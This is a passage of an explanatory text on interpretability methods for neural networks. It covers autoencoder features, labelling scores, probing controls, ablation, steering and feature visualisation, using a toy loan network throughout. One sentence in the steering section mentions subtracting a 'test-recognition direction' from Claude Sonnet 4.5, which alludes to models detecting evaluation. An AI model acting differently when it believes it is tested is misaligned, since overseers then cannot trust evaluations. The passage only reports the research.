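Each dᵢ is a direction, a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons, and there are usually many more features than neurons. Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the constants b and cᵢ, and the directions dᵢ to reduce the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. In the two-neuron example, the fᵢ are the formulas above. The autoencoder could also reconstruct the activations for Korean text by combining the citation and dialogue features, but the penalty favours one feature over two.

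Bricken and colleagues applied this to a small language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their main autoencoder turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features, which were relatively easy to interpret. They trained it without using the features' effects on the model's output, so they could use those effects as a separate check. An autoencoder trained on the loan network's hidden layer would have to represent h₃ as accurately as h₂, since leaving out either would raise the reconstruction error.

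### How far to trust a labelling score

An autoencoder can produce far more features than people could label by hand. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its software and the language model Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Researchers often compare autoencoders by how well the automatic descriptions of their features score.

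Those scores depend heavily on how the tests are set up. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the texts, the random choice of examples, the wording of the descriptions and the model that writes them. Together these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation scores on one small model, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. For three of the four kinds of score they tested, the ten best features on one random draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. An analyst choosing features as candidate causes should therefore repeat the scoring with different texts.

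A scorer can also do well on some test sets without using the description. In fuzzing, a scorer sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in the examples that fit and 3.6 in those that did not. A rule that only counted the marks, given how many the non-fitting examples had, reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

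Simulation scores had a similar flaw. In 91% of the stored texts that activated these features, the highest activation was at the middle token, so predicting activity there and nowhere else gave a correlation of 0.73. Chen also found that, for 400 neurons from the original GPT-2 XL data, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.16 with the real activations, while a rule that used only the order of the texts in the file reached 0.23.

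The descriptions still have some value. On ordinary text cut at random points, one scoring model averaged a correlation of 0.33 when given the real descriptions and 0.01 when Chen shuffled them among features. Chen did not find that the flaws had changed which features rank highest. As a remedy, Chen sensibly proposes reporting each score next to the best result available without reading the description.

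Newer labelling agents test and revise their own descriptions. DAFI, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *From Input to Output*, writes prompts that should activate a feature and closely related prompts that should not. Its input score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two sets, so it is low if either rate is low. The closely related prompts make this a harder test than asking whether a description fits the texts that activate the feature most. On 100 features of Google's Gemma-2-2B, DAFI scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for the earlier agent SAGE. Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, reached 94.0% with no budget limit, but Liu and colleagues tested it on only 25 features, and it used about 18 times as much text per feature.

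Labels can score well on average and still be poor for the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, assessed hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation were less interpretable than the rest and more often duplicated one another. They recommend giving these features more weight in evaluations. However, a feature with a large share of the activation can still have little effect on the output if later layers don't use it.

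### Scores for a neuron with no effect

The loan network's h₃ has an outgoing weight of zero, yet it does very well on all the main scores. The table gives each score for the correct label and for a wrong one, computed on the real applicants. For the IoU, applicants take the place of pixels.

| Score | Question it answers | "Owns a car" | "Has a job" |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | How closely do the cases that activate the neuron overlap with the cases that show the concept? | 1.00 | 0.90 |
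| Probe accuracy | How often can a classifier recover the property from the activation? | 100% | 95% |
| Share of matching inputs that activate the neuron (Dalal and colleagues) | How reliably does the concept come with activity? | 100% | 95% |
| Simulation correlation | How well does the description predict when the activation rises and falls? | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Net2Vec's score measures IoU for a weighted combination of units, and DAFI's input score measures whether prompts that fit the description activate the feature while near misses do not. All of these scores measure how activations relate to inputs. If we changed h₃'s outgoing weight from 0 to 100, car ownership would dominate the lending decision, but every number in the table would stay the same.

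Even the wrong label scores 0.90 on simulation, while only about 0.3% of GPT-2 XL's neurons reached 0.8. An analyst can rule out that label by setting the inputs separately. If a coin flip decides each applicant's car input, h₃ changes with the coin flip and its correlation with employment falls to zero. Olah and colleagues similarly tested units that seemed to detect curves by showing the network artificial curves at many angles and rotating real images. Each unit was active only near a particular angle. Unlike a correlation, such experiments establish what causes a neuron to activate, but they don't measure the effects of that activation.

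*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Network Dissection doesn't test whether removing a unit would change how the network handles the concept assigned to it. OpenAI acknowledges that its neuron descriptions have the same limitation. For example, the description "active at full stops" would be accurate whether the neuron makes a capital letter more likely in the next word or helps count sentences.

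DAFI produces a second description of each feature, based on which words become more likely when it amplifies the feature. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a feature that is active for words such as "cat" and "kitten" makes "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The two descriptions had different meanings for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable.

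## Testing whether a labelled neuron drives the output

We can tell from h₃'s outgoing weight that it has no effect on the output, despite its perfect labelling scores. In a large network, the practical way to find such neurons is to change a neuron's activation and measure how the output changes. Many researchers began with the more modest question of whether we can learn anything about the activations from a probe's accuracy.

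### Controls for probes

A large enough probe can learn a task by itself, using the activations only to recognise the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this on part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as "noun". The probe used activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. In the control task, every distinct word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

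| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden neurons does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make individual words easier to recognise.

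*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the reasoning behind the control. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations usually identify the word, which is most of the information needed to look up its tag, so the score on random tags doesn't measure only what the probe can learn by itself, as the control intends. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the activations as well as the probe.

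High selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the property, either. A probe on h₃ correctly predicts car ownership for every applicant. If applicants are instead labelled by coin flip, the same probe is right about half the time for new applicants. Its selectivity is therefore about 50 points, even though h₃ has no effect on the output.

Real networks also encode information that doesn't help with their task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some models saw only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose the answer. Others saw the same number of ordinary pairs. Probes then predicted tense from the models' activations on new sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. Their accuracy was 78% to 83% for the models trained only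 on the past tense and 80% to 83% for the others.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers representing words, which the models had inherited from earlier training. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, again for both groups. In another test, the models had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into half the strings at random, and probes still detected it well above chance. Models with fewer neurons retained less of this noise.

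### Removing a property

If a model uses a property, deleting it from the activations should make the model's predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried this on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Their method trains a linear probe for the property and finds the direction w (scaled to length 1) that the probe relies on. It then removes that direction from every list of activations a:

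a′ = a − (a·w)w

It trains a new probe on the remaining activations, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. It then runs the altered activations through the rest of the model.

Any large change to the activations could make BERT's predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

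| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

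A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet deleting this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was essentially unrelated to how much deletion reduced BERT's accuracy, although six properties are few for this comparison. The result also depends on whether BERT's input includes the word it has to predict, as it did in the table. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions.

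The size of the effect depends heavily on how the property is deleted. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests. With the original method, deleting grammatical relations took 779 projections, although BERT represents each word with only 768 numbers. Accuracy fell by 85 points, but it fell even further with the same number of random projections. Mean projection removes only one direction per class, the difference between the average activations inside and outside the class, and it lowered accuracy by 15 points. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered it by 7. Random removal on the same scale lowered accuracy by less than half a point in both cases. The newer methods therefore give much stronger evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations,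 but one estimate of the effect is about twice the other.

Precise removal doesn't solve the problem of correlated properties, as deleting car ownership from the loan network's hidden layer shows. On average, (h₁, h₂, h₃) is (0.475, 0.95, 1) for car owners and (0.025, 0.05, 0) for everyone else. The difference, (0.45, 0.9, 1), includes h₁ and h₂ because most car owners have jobs. Mean projection along this direction lowers the score of an applicant with a car, a job and no home from 1 to −0.7. The lender now rejects everyone who has a job but no home, which changes a quarter of all decisions and makes car ownership appear to matter.

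LEACE would also change the scores. The score is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, and LEACE leaves no such sum correlated with car ownership, so the 1.8-point gap between car owners and others would have to disappear.

Elazar and colleagues use a second control for this problem, in which they give the deleted labels back to the model, retrain its final part and check whether performance recovers. It would recover here, because car ownership alone reproduces 95% of the decisions. Removing one random direction from a large network would have almost no effect, so car ownership could pass both controls.

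### Switching off labelled units

Removing a single neuron is a more direct test, and for a while the results seemed to show that labels were useless. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit of several image classifiers a class selectivity score:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for photographs of cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. (A probe's selectivity is a different quantity.) Morcos and colleagues then fixed each unit at zero and measured how much the network's overall error increased. The correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was 0.095 in a network that classifies handwritten digits and −0.428 in one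 that classifies small photographs. They concluded that explanations based on highly selective units might be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found the same weak effect on overall accuracy, but also measured each class separately. In a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they switched off a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Averaging hides such losses because a 50-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.14 points. Switching off selective units also tended to cause the largest losses for individual classes. The two studies therefore agree on the measurements, and Morcos and colleagues' conclusion came from averaging over classes that the units barely affect.

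The clearest results come from *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which studied another classifier of places, VGG-16, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked the units by how much accuracy for that class fell on the training images when each unit was switched off. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on other images. The class accuracies below are for telling ski resorts apart from all other places, where guessing gives 50%.

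| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. The other classes showed the same pattern, and removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average.

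These are real causal effects, but they support the labels only indirectly, because Bau and colleagues selected the units by the damage they caused and looked up the labels afterwards. A stricter test would select every unit labelled "snow" and predict which classes would suffer without them. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* puts the average loss for a class at around 8% and predicts that removing all 37 units labelled "airplane" from another network would barely affect its recognition of airplanes. This prediction is a guess, and the collapse after removing 20 units shows that groups can matter far more than single units. But Bau and colleagues' groups mix several labels, so their result doesn't refute the prediction.

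Their experiments with an image generator test the labels more directly, because the concept appears in the output. In a network that draws churches, switching off 20 units labelled "tree" removed more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. The network also drew the parts of buildings that the trees had covered. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors where a door made sense, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky. The effect of a unit depends on the rest of the image, just as the effect of a home in the loan network depends on having a job.

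Whether networks need selective units at all is a separate question. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Leavitt and Morcos penalized class selectivity during training and found that networks did not need selectivity and sometimes did better without it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that ablation cannot answer this question because it only tests what a network uses after training. It adds that single ablations can mislead when several units do the same job. Someone explaining one trained network, however, needs to know what that network uses.

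### What to put in the neuron's place

The studies above replaced activations with zero. An analyst could also use the neuron's average activation, or its activation on a different input chosen at random (resampling). The choice can change the conclusion, even in the loan network. The network's average score is 1, and the averages of h₁ and h₂ are 0.25 and 0.5.

| Neuron | Replacement | Change in mean score | Decisions that change |
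|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | zero | −0.5 | 0% |
| h₁ | average | 0 | 50% |
| h₁ | resampled | 0 | 12.5% |
| h₂ | zero | −0.5 | 25% |
| h₂ | average | 0 | 50% |
| h₂ | resampled | 0 | 37.5% |
| h₃ | any | 0 | 0% |

Setting h₁ or h₂ to zero lowers the mean score by the same amount, but affects different groups of applicants. Removing h₁ lowers the score by 2 points for the quarter of applicants with both a job and a home, while removing h₂ lowers it by 1 point for the half with a job. Only removing h₂ changes any decisions, because applicants with a job and no home need it to reach the threshold.

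Replacing either neuron with its average changes individual scores but leaves the mean score at 1, so the mean alone could suggest that neither neuron matters. Fixing h₁ at its average of 0.25 makes it contribute 0.5 points to every score, which is just enough for the lender to accept every applicant. Real applicants only produce h₁ values of 0 or 1. Resampling uses only values that occur, but it can combine them in ways that never occur, such as an active h₁ in someone without a job.

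For h₁, zero is the most natural replacement value, because it gives an applicant with a job and a home exactly the same hidden state as an applicant with a job and no home. In other networks a neuron may never be close to zero, and then the average or a resampled value is easier to defend. But using the average can do more damage than using zero. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their averages did significantly more damage to a classifier of small photographs than fixing them at zero. Researchers should therefore report the replacement value with a neuron's effect size, and the changes for individual inputs as well as their mean.

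### Testing descriptions and sparse features

A written description of a neuron implies both that the neuron is active for certain texts and that it carries the described concept to the output. An analyst can test these claims separately. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested both for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. For the first test, Jing Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron, and 50% of those that activated the neuron fitted the description.

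A high simulation score did not rule out these errors, partly because each score was based on only ten excerpts. For example, if a neuron is active only for "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001", the description can still get a perfect score when none of the excerpts contains "2001".

The second test involved copying activations from one run of the model into another. If a set of neurons carries the concept "year", copying its activations from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The test also included similar swaps with unit conversion, comparisons of numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as randomly chosen neurons, except for descriptions about numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words did much better.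 In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect.

This result is poor for the descriptions but fairly good for using activations to choose candidates. It also suggests that single neurons are too small a unit for such concepts, since Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping one neuron was enough to change the answer as predicted.

The usual scores for sparse autoencoder features, which are meant to be better units than neurons, can be just as high when the underlying model is untrained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and fuzzing tests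 scored the descriptions. In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores, particularly the larger models. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave every word a new random embedding each time it occurred.

The descriptions of the random models' features can be accurate, because a random network still passes on information about which word it received, and a feature can be active for just that word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, while features of random models mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. They argue that high average scores are not evidence that autoencoders find something extra in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra.

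*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such random networks as a routine comparison for every interpretability method. In its example, a probe on a version of BERT with random weights predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. The comparison takes little compute and removes some false discoveries, but it wouldn't remove h₃, because a trained network can properly learn a feature that has no influence on its output.

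### Steering and concept scores

Instead of deleting a property, researchers can add its direction to the activations and check whether the output changes. This is called steering, and it has had mixed results. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which probes were accurate but steering along the same directions did not reliably change behaviour, and another from that year in which steering made models refuse requests. Subtracting the test-recognition direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 also had a clear effect. The paired descriptions in DAFI often did not match, which showed that a label alone is a poor guide to the effect on the output.

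In the loan network, changing activations along a direction labelled "car ownership" may or may not change the score, depending on how the direction was found. The linear probe that separates car owners from others by the widest margin uses h₃ alone, and adding any amount to h₃ leaves the score unchanged. But adding the difference between the two groups' average activations, (0.45, 0.9, 1), raises every score by 2 × 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.8 points. This second direction changes the score only through its h₁ and h₂ components, so "car ownership" is the wrong name for it.

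A newer approach trains probes on the results of interventions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies hidden states from the step-by-step reasoning of two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and trains probes to predict which copies will lead to a successful answer. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the study also trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The result of an intervention is a much better target for a probe than a human label, but predicting that a copied state will work doesn't explain what in the state makes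 it work.

Other researchers have tried to put a number on a concept's importance. The best-known method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. To measure how much stripes matter for "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in some layer, and takes the direction v that points towards stripes. For each zebra picture, the gradient of the zebra logit shows whether a small step along v would raise the logit. The score is

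TCAV = share of zebra pictures for which (gradient of the logit)·v > 0

Repeating the procedure with random pictures in place of the stripes shows whether the score could be due to chance.

A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step towards stripes would raise the logit for 90% of the zebra pictures, but not by how much, because the method counts only the signs of the gradients. The score can also jump when the direction changes slightly. In the loan network, the direction that uses only h₃ gives car ownership a score of 0. If the classifier also puts a tiny positive weight on h₂, which is likely because car owners usually have jobs, every gradient becomes positive and the score becomes 1. The comparison with random examples would not detect this problem, because car ownership and employment really are correlated.

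Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, aimed for actual amounts. They approximate the network's score for an image I by a sum over concepts:

ŷ ≈ α₁(I)·y₁ + α₂(I)·y₂ + … + αₙ(I)·yₙ + b

Here yᵢ measures how strongly the network detects concept i, such as a dog's ear, and αᵢ(I)·yᵢ is that concept's contribution. A second network, with 152 layers, computes the weights α for each image. When trained only to match the score, it tends to attribute the score to a few concepts and almost nothing to the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore pushed the weights towards the original network's gradients early in training, then gradually weakened this constraint.

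They also checked the contributions by intervention, which few such methods do. In networks that recognise dogs, they removed all the units for one body part at a time, measured the drop in the score, and rescaled the drops to add up to the whole score. The average error of the estimated contributions was 8.9% of the mean score with gradient guidance and 16.4% without it. The two versions classified images about equally well, with average accuracies differing by at most 1.1 points for each type of network. As with the rule surrogates, matching the output did not show which contributions were right.

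Because of the rescaling, even the reference values are not the direct effects of removing a feature. For a loan applicant with a job, a home and a score of 3, removing the job lowers the score by 3 and removing the home lowers it by 2. Rescaling these drops to add up to 3 gives 1.8 and 1.2, and no removal lowers the score by either amount.

A second experiment explains a network's score for "attractive" faces using its scores for 39 other attributes, such as "goatee". The network computes all 40 scores as separate outputs from shared activations. Overwriting the goatee score would not change the attractiveness score, so the contributions in that experiment describe associations between outputs.

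### From an effect to its causes

At their best, these methods can produce a correct effect size for a neuron with a readable name. Suppose an analyst sets each loan applicant's job input by coin flip and finds that h₂ depends only on that input. The analyst then sets h₂ to zero and finds that everyone with a job loses exactly 1 point. "The neuron that detects a job adds 1 point" is now a tested causal statement about an internal part of the model, which neither a rule nor a probe could have provided.

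A homeowner who gets a job gains 3 points, because the job also activates h₁. Ablating h₂ measures only the 1 point that passes through h₂, so it understates the effect of getting the job.

The label can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the analyst's list of concepts contained "owns a home" but no combinations, h₁ would get that label with an IoU of 0.5, far above Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. Ablation would correctly show that h₁ adds 2 points whenever it is active. From the label and the effect, the analyst would probably conclude that owning a home adds 2 points, but it adds nothing for someone without a job.

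To get from an input to the output, the analyst has to know how much each neuron changes when the input changes, and how much the output changes as a result. For a homeowner who gets a job, h₁ and h₂ both rise by 1, and multiplying by their outgoing weights gives the full effect:

1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3

This sum is simple because the loan network has one hidden layer and its score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. In VGG-16, three more layers separate the "snow" unit from the ski-resort logit. Switching the unit off measures its total effect through all of them, but doesn't show which later neurons carry that effect or how much each contributes.

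## Examples made by optimising an input

The third family of methods explains a network through prototypes, real or synthetic. To create a synthetic prototype, a program optimises an input to make the activation of a chosen neuron or the score of a chosen class as high as possible. Researchers call this activation maximisation or feature visualisation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation, unlike real photographs, can separate the causes of a neuron's activity from things that merely accompany them.

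### Following the gradient

Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input:

1. Fill an image x with random noise.
2. Run the network and record the target a(x), which can be a neuron's activation, a whole unit's average activation or a class logit.
3. Compute the gradient of a(x) with respect to every pixel.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises a(x): x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
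5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

*Feature Visualization* used 2,560 optimisation steps for most of its images. It recommends maximising a class's logit rather than its probability, because the optimiser can raise the probability just by making the other classes less likely.

The procedure also works on the loan network if we let each input take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose the noise sets the car to 0.4, the job to 0.6 and the home to 0.7, for a score of 1.2. The gradient is 0 for the car, 3 for the job and 2 for the home. With η = 0.1, the first step raises both job and home to 0.9 and the score to 2.5. The second step takes both to their limit of 1, where the score is 3. The car stays at its starting value of 0.4, so runs that start from different noise would end with different car values. Someone who compared several runs would correctly conclude that the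 car does not matter.

For image classifiers, plain optimisation usually produces a picture full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the neuron. *Feature Visualization* links these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. The patterns do cause the activation, but they never occur in photographs, so they reveal little about how the network handles photographs.

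### Keeping the image natural

Researchers therefore add a term that penalises unnatural inputs:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) measures how unnatural the input is, and λ sets its weight. The simplest choices of R need no knowledge of what photographs contain. Total variation, for example, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is large for speckled images and small for smooth ones, but it also penalises real edges. Another common technique shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, which suppresses patterns that work only in one exact position. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing networks through sparse-autoencoder features, combines total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations to visualise those features.

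A stronger approach is to learn what natural images look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G, a second network that turns a list of numbers c into a realistic image. They adjusted the list instead of the pixels:

c* = argmax [a(G(c)) − λ‖c‖]

Here ‖c‖ is the length of the list as a vector, and λ was only 0.005 because it was mostly the generator that kept the image realistic. The results looked far more like photographs than earlier ones, but Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was.

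If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a neuron, we can't tell from the photograph alone whether the grass contributes. Nguyen and colleagues argue that we can be more confident it does if an image synthesised for the "lawn mower" neuron contains grass. But a generator trained on photographs may have learned that lawn mowers appear with grass, and may add the grass itself. Nguyen and colleagues report evidence that the overall layout of their images does not come from the generator, but a correct layout could still include an irrelevant background. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that the risk of misleading correlations grows as the extra term pushes more strongly towards realistic images.

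In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) tried to produce natural examples without a generator or a collection of test images. Their method starts with noise and adjusts it until the network considers all classes about equally likely. It then raises one class's logit while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels and applying strong random transformations. The method still depends on some real data, because they chose the transformations from 125 settings by comparing the resulting activations with those for 100 photographs of goldfish.

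### The ideal loan applicant

On the loan network with yes-or-no inputs, two applicants reach the maximum score of 3. Both have a job and a home, but only one has a car. Suppose R(x) is −ln p(x), where p(x) is the share of real applicants with those inputs. With λ = 0.5, the objective is

- with a car: 3 + 0.5 × ln 0.2375 ≈ 2.28
- without a car: 3 + 0.5 × ln 0.0125 ≈ 0.81

The program picks the applicant with the car for any positive λ. The car appears in the example because most people with a job have one, although it adds nothing to the score. Without the extra term, whether the applicant had a car was arbitrary, which at least hinted that the car had no effect.

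*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-designed penalties may introduce outside biases, and proposes a method that relies on the distribution of images instead. For the loan network, a better model of the applicants would not help, because p(x) is already exactly right and its accuracy is why the car appears.

The example also gives no way to divide the 3 points between job and home. Many formulas give 3 points to someone with both and 0 to someone with neither:

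| Score formula | Job only | Home only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ + 2·x₂·x₃ (the loan network) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| x₃ + 2·x₂·x₃ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2x₂ + x₃ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3·x₂·x₃ | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All four formulas have the same ideal applicant. Adding an example with the lowest possible score, such as someone with no car, job or home, would not distinguish the formulas either. It would also make the car look more important, because the two examples would differ in all three inputs.

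Some newer methods try to remove irrelevant content from the image. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those from real reference images, instead of maximising an activation. To visualise a hidden neuron, it first weights each activation by its estimated relevance to that neuron. Without this weighting, the image for a neuron that responds to birds' beaks might include grass, because grass often appears behind birds.

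The weighting would work on the loan network, because h₃ has no relevance to the score and so the optimisation would not push the car input towards 1. In a deep network, the picture can be no more reliable than the relevance estimates, which depend on the assumptions of the attribution method used.

### What people can predict from the images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* help people predict what activates units of InceptionV1. In the first experiment, ten participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and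 real photographs in others.

Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs, and there was no significant difference between people who knew about such networks and people who did not. With one reference image instead of eighteen, accuracy was about 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph.

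The photographs had an advantage, because the new images were also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how networks handle natural inputs. That is reasonable, but participants can do well on this task by using any feature that accompanies the cause. Suppose we show someone real loan applicants who score 3, then ask which of two new applicants scores 3 and which scores 0. Suppose also that 95% of applicants who score 3 have a car, compared with 5% of those who score 0. A participant who wrongly believes that having a car raises the score picks the applicant with a car, or guesses if both or neither have one. Only the applicant who scores 3 has a car in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of pairs, and guessing is right in half of the 9.5% that are ties. The participant is therefore right 95% of the time without knowing anything about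 the cause.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the causal claim directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, which meant predicting the result of an intervention on the image.

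The study recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of the 250 who passed its quality checks, 50 in each of five conditions. The conditions were synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and no reference images.

| Basis for the choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, mixed or blurred images | 66–67% |
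| No reference images | 60% |
| Always choosing the copy in which the main object is easier to see | 63% |
| Always choosing the copy whose patch covers less contrast | 63% |

Synthetic images helped participants by about 7 percentage points, no more than ordinary photographs did, and two simple rules that ignore the unit came within 4 points of the synthetic images. If synthetic images isolated causes, they should have had their clearest advantage in this test. Inattention is unlikely to explain the small benefit, because the two lead researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the other participants.

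The test has limits. A square patch of fixed size may cover only part of the relevant feature, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. The test also measured only the unit's activation, so even a perfect result would not have shown how the unit affects the network's answer. But Zimmermann and colleagues knew the right answers because they had moved the patch across each photograph and measured the activation. Anyone who can run the network can do the same, which also gives the size of the patch's effect on the activation.

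Better networks and images have only partly changed this result. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) repeated the comparison between synthetic images and photographs on several classifiers, including one trained to resist adversarial examples. Synthetic images were more useful for that classifier than for its ordinary counterpart, but photographs were still far more helpful for every model.

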